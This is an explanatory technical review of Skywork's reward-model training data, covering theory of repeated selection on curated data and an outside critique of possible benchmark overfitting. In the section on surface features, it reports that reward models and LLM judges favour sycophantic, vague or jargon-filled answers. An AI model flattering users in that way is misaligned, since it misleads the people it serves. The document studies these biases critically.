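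Even at 86% agreement, people would dispute about 3.6 million of the 26 million kept labels. If the best reward model admitted most pairs on its own, 78% is the more relevant figure, and the number of disputed labels could approach 5.7 million. Any bias these labels share matters more than their number, but an overall agreement rate can't reveal it. Breaking the results down by task, answer length and the model that wrote each answer would have been a better test.

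The hard part of RM-Bench, which pairs a correct answer with a more polished wrong one, offers indirect evidence on style. Skywork's two older models ranked 49.3% and 42.1% of these pairs correctly, worse than guessing, while the main new model ranked 86.5% correctly. It seems unlikely that the selection strengthened a preference for polish, unless the test data had leaked into training, which a later section examines. In another internal test, on human preferences held out from training, the same model matched people's choices 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. Neither test separates the effect of the second stage from that of the first.

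### Eight rounds with and without human guidance

The version of the pipeline without human guidance fell behind in the first round of the eight-round comparison by Liu, Zeng and colleagues. The table gives the average benchmark score of a reward model trained on all the data collected up to each round.

| Round | Uncurated data | Human guidance | Human guidance, with flipped pairs | No human guidance | No human guidance, with flipped pairs |
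|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| 2 | 71.5 | 74.5 | 77.5 | 72.5 | 72.0 |
| 3 | 71.0 | 74.8 | 78.8 | 72.0 | 71.5 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| 5 | 72.5 | 76.8 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 72.8 |
| 6 | 72.0 | 77.0 | 82.2 | 73.0 | 73.2 |
| 7 | 71.8 | 77.2 | 82.3 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

Eight rounds without human guidance achieved about as much as one round with it. Flipped pairs added between 2.0 and 5.2 points in every row when there was guidance, but without it they lowered the score in seven of the nine rows and never raised it by more than 0.3. This matches the arithmetic of flipping, which helps only when the filter is good at recognising wrong labels. However, the flipped pairs in these rounds had failed both human labelling and LLM annotation, so the result does not test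 flipping by reward models alone.

The slow progress without guidance resembles a known problem in self-training. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) calls it "confirmation bias" when a network overfits to its own wrong labels. *Enhancing Self-Training Methods* (Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues, 2023) explains that this bias keeps the labels from improving, so performance often levels off after a few rounds. In Skywork's run, performance had not clearly levelled off, since the two highest scores without flipped pairs came in rounds 7 and 8. But the gains were small, and the team reports no repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance.

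*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* also recommends including a minimum number of correctly labelled examples in every training batch, as a steady correction. Skywork trained its final models in batches of 10,240 pairs. If about 100,000 gold pairs were mixed evenly into the 26 million, each batch would contain about 39. The team doesn't mention giving the gold pairs extra weight, so they probably influenced the final models mostly through the filter.

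The run without human guidance still relied indirectly on human labels. It reused pairs from the main run, many of which the team had found by searching near mistakes on the gold set. It may also have used the main run's reward-model checkpoints, which the team had chosen with gold labels. Both would have helped this run, so the true gap could be larger. However, the training data with human guidance included the gold pairs themselves, so part of the gap comes from training directly on human labels.

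Liu, Zeng and colleagues attribute the largest gains to the second stage, but they did not test it without human guidance, citing time and annotation costs. The main model's final average of 85.8 is 6.8 points above the 79.0 that the guided data reached after eight rounds, although the eight-round experiment used an early version of the dataset and its average may not cover the same benchmarks. These results don't show how much of that gain required the gold reward model and how much would have come from adding 25 million pairs with any reasonable filter.

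The team could answer much of this with a smaller experiment. It could draw four random sets of pairs from the second-stage pool and filter the first with the best reward model alone, the second with the gold reward model alone, the third with both, and the fourth with a reward model and judges that had never used gold labels. It could then cut each filtered set to a million pairs, train the same reward model on each, and test the resulting models on fresh labels from people who had no part in making the gold set.

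## What repeated training on selected data does in theory and in experiments

Skywork's eight rounds were a single run of one pipeline, so they are weak evidence of what repeated selection does in general. Most of the theory is about generators (models that produce text or images), because a generator trained on a selection of its own outputs is a simple loop to analyse.

### The basic loop

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, set out the model that later papers build on. Their example is the image generator Midjourney, which draws four pictures for each request and lets the user enlarge a favourite. Enlarged pictures end up in public datasets, where later models train on them. The loop has three steps:

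1. The model produces K outputs.
2. A person picks one. The chance of picking output x is e^r(x) divided by the sum of e^r over all K outputs, where r is the reward. For two outputs, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. After many such picks, the developer trains the next model on the picked outputs alone and returns to step 1.

Suppose the next model reproduces the picked outputs in exactly the proportions in which people picked them. If K is large, then

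p_new(x) = p_old(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the old model's outputs)

The denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1. It is the same for every output, so each round multiplies the ratio of two outputs' probabilities by e raised to the difference in their rewards.

In this example, two kinds of answer have rewards 1 and 0, and each starts with a 50% share. The table gives the share of the kind with reward 1. In the last column, half of each round's training data is original data, which remains evenly split between the two kinds.

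| Round | Many candidates | Two candidates | Many candidates, half original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 72% | 66% |
| 3 | 95% | 82% | 67% |
| Eventually | 100% | 100% | 67% |

The calculation is the same whether the reward is right or mistaken. If people overrate confident wrong answers by one point, the share of those answers rises from 50% to 95% in three rounds.

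Smaller biases take longer to build up. A gap of 0.1 raises the share to only 57% after three rounds, but to 95% after thirty. A rare fault can also spread quickly: with a gap of 1, an answer that starts at 1% reaches 17% after three rounds and 60% after five. An answer that the first model never gives stays at zero, because selection can't create new answers.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that, with many candidates, t rounds of this loop have the same result as RLHF with β = 1/t, where β is the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Ten rounds therefore correspond to a β of 0.1. This is surprising because the generator trains only on picked outputs and never uses a score or a rejected answer. A developer who repeatedly keeps the best outputs and retrains is in effect running RLHF with a penalty that weakens every round.

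They also prove that the average of e^r rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. Progress is therefore fast while rewards differ a lot and slows as they become similar. Eventually, only outputs with the highest reward remain, and even those with slightly lower rewards disappear. Outputs that tie exactly for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to each other.

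### What data from outside the loop can do

Mixing in original data stops this drift at 67% in the example. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that if every round includes a fixed share of real data, the model stays within a bounded distance of the best possible fit to the real data, while its expected e^r stays above the starting level.

Mixing in real data limits good selection as much as bad, so if the favoured answers were correct, their share would also stop at 67%. The protection also depends on the real data being free of the fault. If 80% of the original answers were confident and wrong, mixing them in would pull the model back towards 80%.

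Hostile selection is harder to resist. In image experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that real data moved the outputs back towards the real distribution, but a limited amount was not an adequate defence. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets people's preferences change along with the model instead of assuming a fixed reward. In this setting, the risks include drifting preferences and a loss of diversity, and the choice of reference data becomes part of the design.

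### When people with different preferences make the selections

Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, show that a loop can keep several kinds of output without any real data. For each pick, a program uses one reward with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. With many candidates, the update is

p_new(x) = p_old(x) × [q e^r1(x) / Z1 + (1 − q) e^r2(x) / Z2]

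where Z1 and Z2 are the averages of e^r1 and e^r2 over the old model's outputs.

Suppose people who like long answers make 70% of the picks, people who like short ones make 30%, and each group scores its preferred length three points higher. If long and short answers start out equally common, the share of long answers rises to 68%, then 71%, then 72%, and stays there. Short answers survive because, even when they are uncommon, the people who like them can still find one among many candidates.

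A single reward model trained on both groups' pooled labels would lose them. It would learn that long answers win 68% of comparisons, a reward gap of 0.76. Selecting with that model would raise the share of long answers to 91% after three rounds and eventually to 100%.

The protection weakens when the groups' preferences are less distinct. Long answers settle at 93% with a gap of 1 instead of 3, and short answers disappear with a gap of 0.5. In this two-answer case, the smaller group's favourite survives only if that group makes more than 1 / (1 + e^gap) of the picks. That threshold is 5% for a gap of 3, 27% for a gap of 1 and 38% for a gap of 0.5.

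The general proof assumes bounded rewards, many candidates and a model that fits the selected data exactly. It also requires that the best outputs for the two rewards don't overlap, that the starting model produces some of each, and that every other output loses share in every round. The last condition is demanding because it rules out a good compromise. If half the answers are long and half short, a medium-length answer that scores 2.5 with both groups would gain 16% in a round. Falahati and colleagues say that such a compromise should count as another group of good outputs.

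When the preferences are far enough apart, the final shares match q and 1 − q. The paper describes this as a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for a fair compromise. It is fair only in a limited sense, because the model doesn't adjust its answers to the user. A user who wants a short answer would get a long one 70% of the time.

Several rewards also protect only the qualities on which the rewards differ. If both groups overrate confident wrong answers by one point, both terms in the update contain the same extra factor of e. The share of those answers then rises from 50% to 95% in three rounds, as it does under one reward.

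### How well the mixture worked in practice

The main image experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each of 25 rounds, Falahati and colleagues generated 50,000 pictures, selected 2,500 and retrained. The reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed a preferred class, such as airplanes. In the table, entropy measures how evenly the pictures cover the classes, with a maximum of 2.30. FID measures distance from real pictures, so lower is better.

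| Preferences used for selection | Entropy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| One class | 0.03 | 100.0 |
| Two classes, 70% and 30% | 0.04 | 83.2 |
| Two classes, 60% and 40% | 0.79 | 80.2 |
| Two classes, equal | 1.10 | 77.6 |
| Three classes, equal | 1.36 | 64.2 |
| Five classes, equal | 1.69 | 35.9 |

Using more preferences helped a great deal when they had equal weight. Some of the improvement in FID is unsurprising, because real CIFAR-10 images cover all ten classes.

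The 70–30 result is a serious exception. If the final shares had matched the selection weights, entropy would have been at least 0.61. It was 0.04, which means that more than 99% of the pictures fell into one class and the preference that determined 30% of the picks had almost no lasting effect. Falahati and colleagues say that unequal weights cause partial collapse, but they don't explain why it happened at 70–30. The rewards may have been too weakly scaled to separate the classes, or the generator may have been unable to maintain the smaller group.

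They also replaced the classifier with three reward models that score pictures. Selecting with one model gave an FID of roughly 60 to 72, selecting with two gave 52 to 58, and selecting with all three gave about 44. When a pair left out the model that scores beauty, the variety of beauty scores collapsed nearly as much as it did with a single reward model.

The experiment closest to chat-model training used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5. In each of 30 rounds, the model wrote 500 continuations of UltraFeedback prompts and was trained on a selection of them. Selecting only for helpfulness reduced safety, and vice versa. An equal mixture of the two kept both scores competitive and preserved more varied wording. The share of distinct two-word sequences was about 0.60, compared with 0.47 to 0.49. This is encouraging, but the models that made the selections also produced the scores, so a fault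 in either model could have gone unnoticed.

### When two models train on each other's selections

More human selection can make a model worse if another model supplies some of its data. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study two models that each train on real data and on both selected and unselected outputs, some of them from the other model. They prove that both models converge if the share of real data is high enough. The proof requires loss functions that curve upwards everywhere, and a neural network's loss generally doesn't do this as a function of its parameters.

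Once the models have settled, a slightly larger share of selected data changes the first model's reward in proportion to

g · (S h)

Here h is the direction in which the selected data pushes the model, and g is the direction that raises its reward fastest. The matrix S describes how that push changes as the two models keep learning from each other. If S turns the push far enough, the product becomes negative, even when h alone would raise the reward.

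Suppose people reward one model for accuracy, and the accurate answers they pick are also less detailed. Each round, this selection raises the model's accuracy by one point and lowers its detail by one point. A second model trains on the first model's answers and produces training data for the first model. For each point of detail missing from the first model's answers, that data is 0.9 points less accurate and half a point less detailed. The table shows the first model's level compared with what it would be without selection.

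| Round | Accuracy | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | +0.10 | −1.50 |
| 3 | −0.35 | −1.75 |
| 4 | −0.58 | −1.88 |
| Eventually | −0.80 | −2.00 |

The model ends up less accurate even though people select for accuracy in every round. A developer who looked only at the first round would conclude that selection was working.

Zhang and colleagues give their own example with a text model and an image model. But with the numbers they chose, an error in one direction grows by a factor of about 1.64 on each pass through both models, so training would never settle at the point where they calculate the harm. Training does settle with the invented numbers above, so the effect doesn't depend on that flaw.

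In their experiment on CIFAR-10, one image model's reward favoured warm colours and the other's favoured cool ones. Each round used 8,000 pictures per model, half real and half selected. The researchers then gave the warm model 2,000 more selected pictures, which raised the selected share of its data to 60%. This increased the warm model's reward in the four settings where no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but lowered it in a setting where the models exchanged more data. When the models exchanged very large amounts in both directions, both rewards stayed low and the extra selected pictures had little effect.

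When all of the cool model's selected data came from the warm model, more selection for warmth tended to lower the cool model's reward, as one would expect from directly opposed preferences. Adding selected pictures also cut the share of real pictures in the warm model's training data from 50% to 40%, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of selection. The experiment used formulas for colour in place of people throughout.

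Such effects can go unnoticed if developers test only the original tasks. In one experiment, two small language models, one that summarised articles and one that paraphrased short texts, trained only on each other's data. Their scores on their own tasks barely changed, but their scores on the other model's kind of text improved.

### What carries over to filtering preference pairs

A filter like Skywork's chooses among existing answers, whereas a generator produces new ones each round. Only some of the results for generators therefore apply to such a filter.

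| Result for generators | For a reward model that filters existing pairs |
|---|---|
| Selection favours whatever the selector overrates | Carries over, because the filter accepts wrong labels that match its own bias |
| The favoured share grows exponentially | Does not carry over to a fixed filter, because a second pass accepts the same pairs |
| Only the highest-reward outputs survive | Does not carry over, because many pairs can pass and none of them multiply |
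| Data from outside the loop limits drift | Carries over in principle to independent human labels, but the 67% figure does not |
| Several rewards can preserve several preferences | Carries over only if the data keeps the preferences apart |
| Selection for one model can harm another | Possible if developers train on each other's labels, but the formula is for a different system |

A filter that requires two models to agree discards the pairs on which they differ, including those where both preferences are reasonable. Drawing one of two rewards at random, by contrast, preserves both preferences. Keeping the discarded pairs would not be enough to preserve both in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which would average them into one score.

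A loop arises if a developer retrains the filter on the labels it accepted and runs it again. Errors can then grow at a rate that depends on how much each new filter amplifies the last one's bias. The exponential formula doesn't give that amount. Chat models that label their own answers are closer to the theory because they write new answers in each round, though their implied reward changes as they train.

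The exponential result is most relevant after the filtering, when a finished reward model repeatedly selects a chat model's answers for training. The reward is then fixed and the answers are new, as the theory requires. A small bias that the reward model learned from its labels can become a large one in the chat model.

### How surface features pass from labels to preference models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* measures how labels influence reward models, using five features of answers: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to increase the feature, then rewrote those versions to remove it. Comparing two rewrites keeps the side effects of rewriting from being counted as effects of the feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote determined the preferred answer.

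Four reward models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset and three LLM judges evaluated the same pairs. Across all features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models tended to choose the response with more of a feature (an average correlation of +0.36), while people were slightly more likely to choose the one with less (−0.12).

People also preferred structured answers, so the models' strong preference for them was not necessarily a mistake. The reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs, far less often than on pairs testing vagueness or jargon. LLM judges were especially likely to favor flattery, choosing the sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

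To look for the source, the researchers examined 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer had list structure, it was labelled the preferred answer 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon. The paper describes the labels as human choices, but public collections of this kind also contain labels made by models, so the imbalance may partly come from an older model's bias.

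An imbalance of just 54.4% could explain a strong measured preference for jargon, because the test counts which answer scores higher and ignores by how much. The test's pairs are meant to be alike in everything except one feature. A reward model that had learned a score gap of only 0.18, which corresponds to 54.4%, would pick the jargon in every such pair. A high rate therefore doesn't prove that the feature has a large effect on the reward.

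Repeated selection can amplify even a small gap. If a reward model learned exactly the imbalance in these labels, three rounds of selection with many candidates would raise the share of jargon-filled answers from 50% to 63%, and that of structured answers to 87%, assuming the answers are otherwise equally good.

The evidence that labels cause the bias is mostly correlational, but the attempted remedy is a more direct test. The researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original chosen answer as the winner. They then trained the reward models further on these counterfactual pairs and ordinary ones.

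Average disagreement between models and people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The gap between how often the two chose the answer with more of the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points, from 40.6% to 44.4% |
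| Structure | +4.7 points, from 12.6% to 17.3% |

With only 100 human-judged pairs per feature, the changes for length, sycophancy and structure could be due to chance. The large gains on vagueness and jargon are more convincing, and they show that a reward model's bias changes with the labels it is trained on.

The two increases plausibly occurred because, before the extra training, the reward models already chose structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic ones less often. Training them against these features moved them away from people's choices. A developer therefore needs human judgments on each feature before adding such pairs, to find out whether the model overvalues it.

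## Outside checks on Skywork's benchmark scores

Skywork's highest scores come from its experimental reward model, which has 8 billion parameters. It was trained on all 40 million preference pairs, about a third of which had their labels flipped. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that it averaged 88.6 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, INF-ORM, has 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8.

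Each benchmark gives a reward model a prompt, a better answer and at least one worse answer, and checks whether the model scores the better answer highest. The last column shows what share of INF-ORM's errors disappeared. On RM-Bench, for example, the error rate fell from 24.6% to 4.0%.

| Benchmark | What it tests | INF-ORM | Experimental model | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat, safety and reasoning | 95.1 | 97.8 | 55% |
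| RewardBench 2 | Harder questions with new human prompts | 76.5 | 86.5 | 43% |
| PPE Preference | 16,000 human choices from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots | 64.2 | 79.8 | 44% |
| PPE Correctness | Mathematics, coding and other questions with known answers | 64.4 | 87.2 | 64% |
| RMB | Helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 kinds of task | 70.5 | 89.3 | 64% |
| RM-Bench | Small factual errors and polished wrong answers | 75.4 | 96.0 | 84% |
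| JudgeBench | Difficult knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding | 70.2 | 83.4 | 44% |

On the project's GitHub page, Liu, Zeng and colleagues recommend the main model for most purposes and the experimental model only for research and other non-production uses. The main model averaged 85.8, still 12 points above INF-ORM.

### Why an outsider doubted the scores

Days after the release, Zhilin Wang questioned the results in a blog post, *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Wang, 2025). Wang is the lead author of HelpSteer2, a competing preference dataset from Nvidia, so he had a professional stake in the results but was also well placed to spot problems with them.

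Wang found it implausible that one model could improve so much on every benchmark at once, since scores on the benchmarks don't usually rise together. Among existing models, the correlation between PPE Preference and RewardBench 2 was 0.03. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nearly all the older reward models in Skywork's tables scored between 57 and 65 on PPE Preference, and chance can easily hide a relationship within such a narrow range. Skywork's eight new models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, though either better data or leaked test questions could produce that.

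The JudgeBench result surprised Wang most, because the experimental reward model came close to OpenAI's o3-mini without writing out any reasoning, as o3-mini does. The experimental model scored 83.4 to o3-mini's 86.2 when Skywork gave four categories equal weight. Under the official method, which gives every question equal weight, Wang measured 82% for the experimental model, against 80.9% for o3-mini on the public leaderboard. The reward model's task is easier in one respect, because the answers it reads already contain their reasoning. Its largest lead, however, was on knowledge questions, at 79.9 to 67.5, which Wang then examined.

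He also pointed to Skywork's history. In 2024 Nathan Lambert, the lead author of RewardBench, found that Skywork's first preference dataset overlapped with that benchmark, apparently by accident. Skywork removed the overlapping pairs and retrained its models. The retrained models scored slightly higher on RewardBench, rising from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27-billion-parameter one. The overlap had probably not inflated the original scores much, unless reworded copies remained in the cleaned data. Skywork later used the cleaned dataset as the seed for the new pipeline.

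Wang also questioned why Llama-3.1-8B, though about a year older than Qwen3-8B, scored 6.4 points higher on average after training on the same preference data. He suspected that the Llama model had already been trained on some of the test material. He also cited gaps of 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench, but those figures compare Qwen with the experimental Llama model, which was trained on 14 million extra pairs. When both models are trained on the same data, the gaps are 10.2 and 6.6 points.

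Later results make Llama look less unusual. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained a reward model from Google's Gemma-2-9B, and it averaged 82.8, closer to Llama's 85.8 than to Qwen's 79.3. Some base models may make better reward models. Leakage is still possible, because Gemma could also have been trained on the test material.

### Removing an irrelevant instruction

Wang couldn't inspect the training data, so he looked for signs of overfitting in the models. JudgeBench has 154 knowledge questions taken from a multiple-choice exam. Each prompt ends with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times, such as KKKKK. The repetition probably helps a program find the answer, but it doesn't affect which answer is right.

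Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers, leaving each answer's chosen letter stated once. He then tested five of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter models on the original and edited questions.

| Model | Original | Edited | Drop | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental model | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 points | 21 |
| Main model | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 points | 7 |
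| New Qwen3 model | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 points | 9 |
| Older Llama model, first version | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 points | About 8 |
| Older Llama model, second version | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 points | 9 |

All five models did worse, including one whose training data dates from September 2024, before JudgeBench came out. A drop of about five points may therefore be an ordinary effect of the edit, perhaps because the repeated letters make an answer's conclusion easier to spot. The remaining drop of about eight points in the experimental model, or 12 to 13 questions, needs another explanation.

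The difference between the experimental and main models is 14 questions. If every changed verdict went from right to wrong, that difference is nearly three times its standard error. If each model also gained ten questions it had previously got wrong and lost ten more, the difference is less than twice its standard error. Wang gives only the totals, which don't show how many verdicts changed in each direction, so the evidence that the experimental model is more sensitive than the main one is fairly good but not overwhelming.

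A model with a higher score can also drop further before it reaches chance. Random guessing would score 50%, so the experimental model started 30.5 points above chance and lost 45% of that advantage. The main model lost 19% of its advantage, and the two older Llama models lost 60% to 65% of theirs. By this measure, the experimental model held up worse than the main model but better than the older ones, although the older models started so close to chance that their percentages are unreliable.

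The main model led the second version of the older Llama model by 15.0 points before the edit and 16.2 after it, so the instruction explains none of that lead. The experimental model fell behind the main model, as its lead over the same older model shrank from 20.8 points to 13.0.

The experimental and main models have the same base and share 26 million training pairs, so the extra sensitivity most likely comes from the 14 million additional pairs or the way Skywork flipped them. Wang concluded that the experimental model had overfitted to this part of JudgeBench and had "possibly (but not definitively)" trained on benchmark data. He acknowledged that the test was not perfectly designed.

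It can't distinguish a model that has memorised the questions from one that has only learned to expect their format. Testing the model on new exam questions, with and without the instruction, could separate the two. A model that had learned the format would do well on the new questions as long as they included the instruction, while one that had memorised the old questions would do worse on the new ones either way.

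The test also doesn't measure how much of the overall score comes from overfitting. The knowledge questions count for a quarter of Skywork's JudgeBench score, which is one of seven in the average. Subtracting the full 13.6 points from the knowledge score would lower JudgeBench by 3.4 points and the average from 88.6 to about 88.1. The result is mainly a warning that other benchmarks might have similar problems that deleting this instruction would not reveal.

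### Looking for copied test questions

Liu, Zeng and colleagues tried to keep test questions out of the data by removing any pair that shared at least 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. They found that some matches were only common phrases, so they inspected the matches by hand and classed about 23% as false alarms.

They later ran a wider search and used a large Qwen3 model to sort the new matches into real copies and common phrases. The model found no real copies. They also report a stricter rule for gold labels, which allows no overlap.

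These checks are good evidence against word-for-word copying but weaker evidence against rewording, as Wang had warned before the wider search. A language model can easily rephrase a question so that no long run of words stays the same. In multiple-choice questions, shuffling the options or writing "a." in place of "A)" can prevent a match.

The instruction in Wang's test is 15 words long, not counting its example, so a strict 13-word filter should have removed every pair whose prompt contained it. But a pair with the same instruction and a different question might have counted as a false alarm and stayed in the data. This would explain how a model could learn the format without seeing any test question. It is only a guess, but anyone with the dataset could check it with a text search.

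The team also tested its reward models on pairs, apparently drawn from the dataset, after removing or replacing personal details such as ages and usernames. It reports that the models still got more than 99% of them right. That is surprisingly high, since people agreed with only 86% of the labels that Skywork's two-model filter kept. The models may have memorised these pairs. But the paper doesn't define "right", which may mean only that the edit didn't change the model's ranking, and that would be less worrying.

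### Agreement with people on private data

On Skywork's private set of pairs, the main model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This result is better evidence against the charge of leaked questions, because outsiders have never seen that test.

The smaller reward models make this result more informative. The table compares each model's lead over GPT-4o on the public benchmarks with its lead on the private set.

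| Reward model | Average of seven benchmarks | PPE Preference | Private human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | +4.8 | −0.1 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | +7.4 | +1.8 | +1.3 |
| Main model, 8 billion parameters | +15.4 | +9.6 | +6.9 |

The smallest of these models beats GPT-4o on the benchmark average but loses to it on a private set of human choices. The main model's lead is less than half as large on that set as on the seven benchmarks. The benchmark average alone therefore overstates how well these models predict ordinary people's preferences.

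On PPE Preference, the one benchmark made up of ordinary users' choices, the leads are much closer to those on the private data. If the main model had simply memorised PPE Preference, most of its lead should have disappeared on private data, but most of it remained. This is probably the best evidence that its improvement is real.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues don't report the private set's size or say who labelled it. If its annotators followed the same guidelines as those who made the gold set, the main model had an advantage over GPT-4o that it wouldn't have on other people's labels.

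### Training chat models with the new reward model

Wang also objected that the first version of the paper never tested whether the reward models helped to train a better chat model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues later added this test. They taught two small base models to follow instructions, then trained them with reinforcement learning, using four different reward models and difficult prompts from the preference data. The two right-hand columns give each resulting chat model's average score on four chat benchmarks.

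| Reward model used in training | Its own benchmark average | Llama-3.1-8B chat model | Qwen2.5-7B chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, instruction training only | | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| New Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| New main model, 8 billion parameters | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

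Reward models with higher benchmark averages produced better chat models in both cases. With the main reward model, both chat models also scored slightly higher than the versions released by Meta and Alibaba (40.2 and 51.2). The older 8-billion-parameter reward model made the Llama chat model worse than instruction training alone, so more training doesn't automatically produce these gains.

This largely meets Wang's objection for the main model. But language models judge the answers on these chat benchmarks, and Skywork used language models for most of its labels. A chat model could score well by learning the preferences those models share. The paper doesn't report answer lengths, so some of the gain may come from longer answers, as it did in the self-labelling experiments. A blind comparison of the chat models by people would be more convincing.

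Neither the private human test nor the chat-model experiment included the experimental model, which had the 88.6 average and the 13.6-point drop. The evidence added since Wang's post therefore supports only the main model.

### Choosing data by its benchmark score

A developer who uses benchmark scores to decide which data to keep can overfit to the benchmark without copying any of its questions. The simplest cause is luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good versions of a dataset, and chance typically moves each version's score by one point. The highest score will be about 1.9 points above the average, and the developer will think that version is better.

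Luck of that size can't explain a 15-point improvement. Repeatedly choosing data that resemble the test could raise the score more. In an invented example, each batch of exam-style pairs raises the benchmark score by 1 point but improves answers to ordinary users by only 0.1 points, while each batch of everyday conversations raises both by 0.5. A developer who always adds the batch with the larger benchmark gain will choose the exam-style pairs every time.

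| After ten batches | Benchmark | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-style pairs | +10 | +1 |
| Everyday conversations | +5 | +5 |

The developer picks the exam-style pairs every time and ends up with a better score but a less useful model. The benchmark has in effect become part of training, so it is no longer an independent test, even though a search for copied text would find nothing. This is another form of circularity, because the developer's choices carry information from the test back into the data.

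Wang suspected that Skywork had done something like this, using what it learned from its first dataset. The published method gives some reason for concern. The team chose its checkpoints with gold labels, but it also tracked benchmark scores throughout the project and included the flipped pairs in the experimental model because they raised those scores.

The team's separate tests of nearly 40 public datasets also show which data help with which benchmark. For example, training on 100,000 choices from Chatbot Arena gave the highest score on PPE Preference, 69.4, but an average score of only 61.7. Liu, Zeng and colleagues don't say whether these results influenced which sources they kept.

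The Skywork team suggests that other developers watch benchmark scores and stop when another million pairs adds less than, say, 0.3 points to the average. The team also recommends checking how well the reward model picks the best of several answers, but this check uses PPE Correctness and RMB, which are two of the same benchmarks. A developer who follows this advice should set aside at least one human-labelled test and use it only once, at the end.

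### What outsiders can check now

Of the seven benchmarks, RewardBench 2 is the closest to a fresh test. It came out in June 2025, too late for Skywork's early experiments and only weeks before its models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) uses newly collected human prompts instead of reusing prompts from other tests. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, and its scores correlate closely with how useful reward models are in practice.

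The experimental model scored 10.0 points higher than INF-ORM on this benchmark, a smaller lead than on any other except the original RewardBench, which had little room for improvement. Its lead was smaller still over LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter system that breaks a request into separate checks. LMUnit scored 82.1, against 84.1 for Skywork's main model and 86.5 for the experimental one. Skywork's models still came first, which is impressive for their size, but these results are from mid-2025 and newer models may have overtaken them.

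The weights of all eight models are public, so anyone can rerun the benchmarks. Wang's scores on the original JudgeBench knowledge questions were within two points of Skywork's for all three new models he tested. The reported scores seem accurate, and the disagreement is about what they measure.

Wang reported in July 2025 that Skywork had no plans to release the training data. In April 2026, the project's GitHub page still linked to the eight models but to no dataset. Outsiders therefore can't search the 40 million pairs for reworded test questions, train another model on them, or check the gold labels.

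Outside checks also can't resolve inconsistencies in the paper's account of how Skywork made the data. The current version lists GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 among the judges used in the final stage of labelling. Both came out in August 2025, after Skywork had released its reward models, yet the benchmark scores haven't changed. The list may include judges from later experiments, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

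Wang saw a wider problem in that developers have an incentive to withhold their data. Publishing it exposes any overlap with a benchmark, whereas a developer who releases only a model can top the same leaderboard with little risk of discovery. He proposed that leaderboards label each model by how much its developer has released, and that some benchmarks keep their questions private. Private tests would be easy to run on Skywork's models, because an organiser can download the weights and score new human-labelled pairs without showing them to the company.
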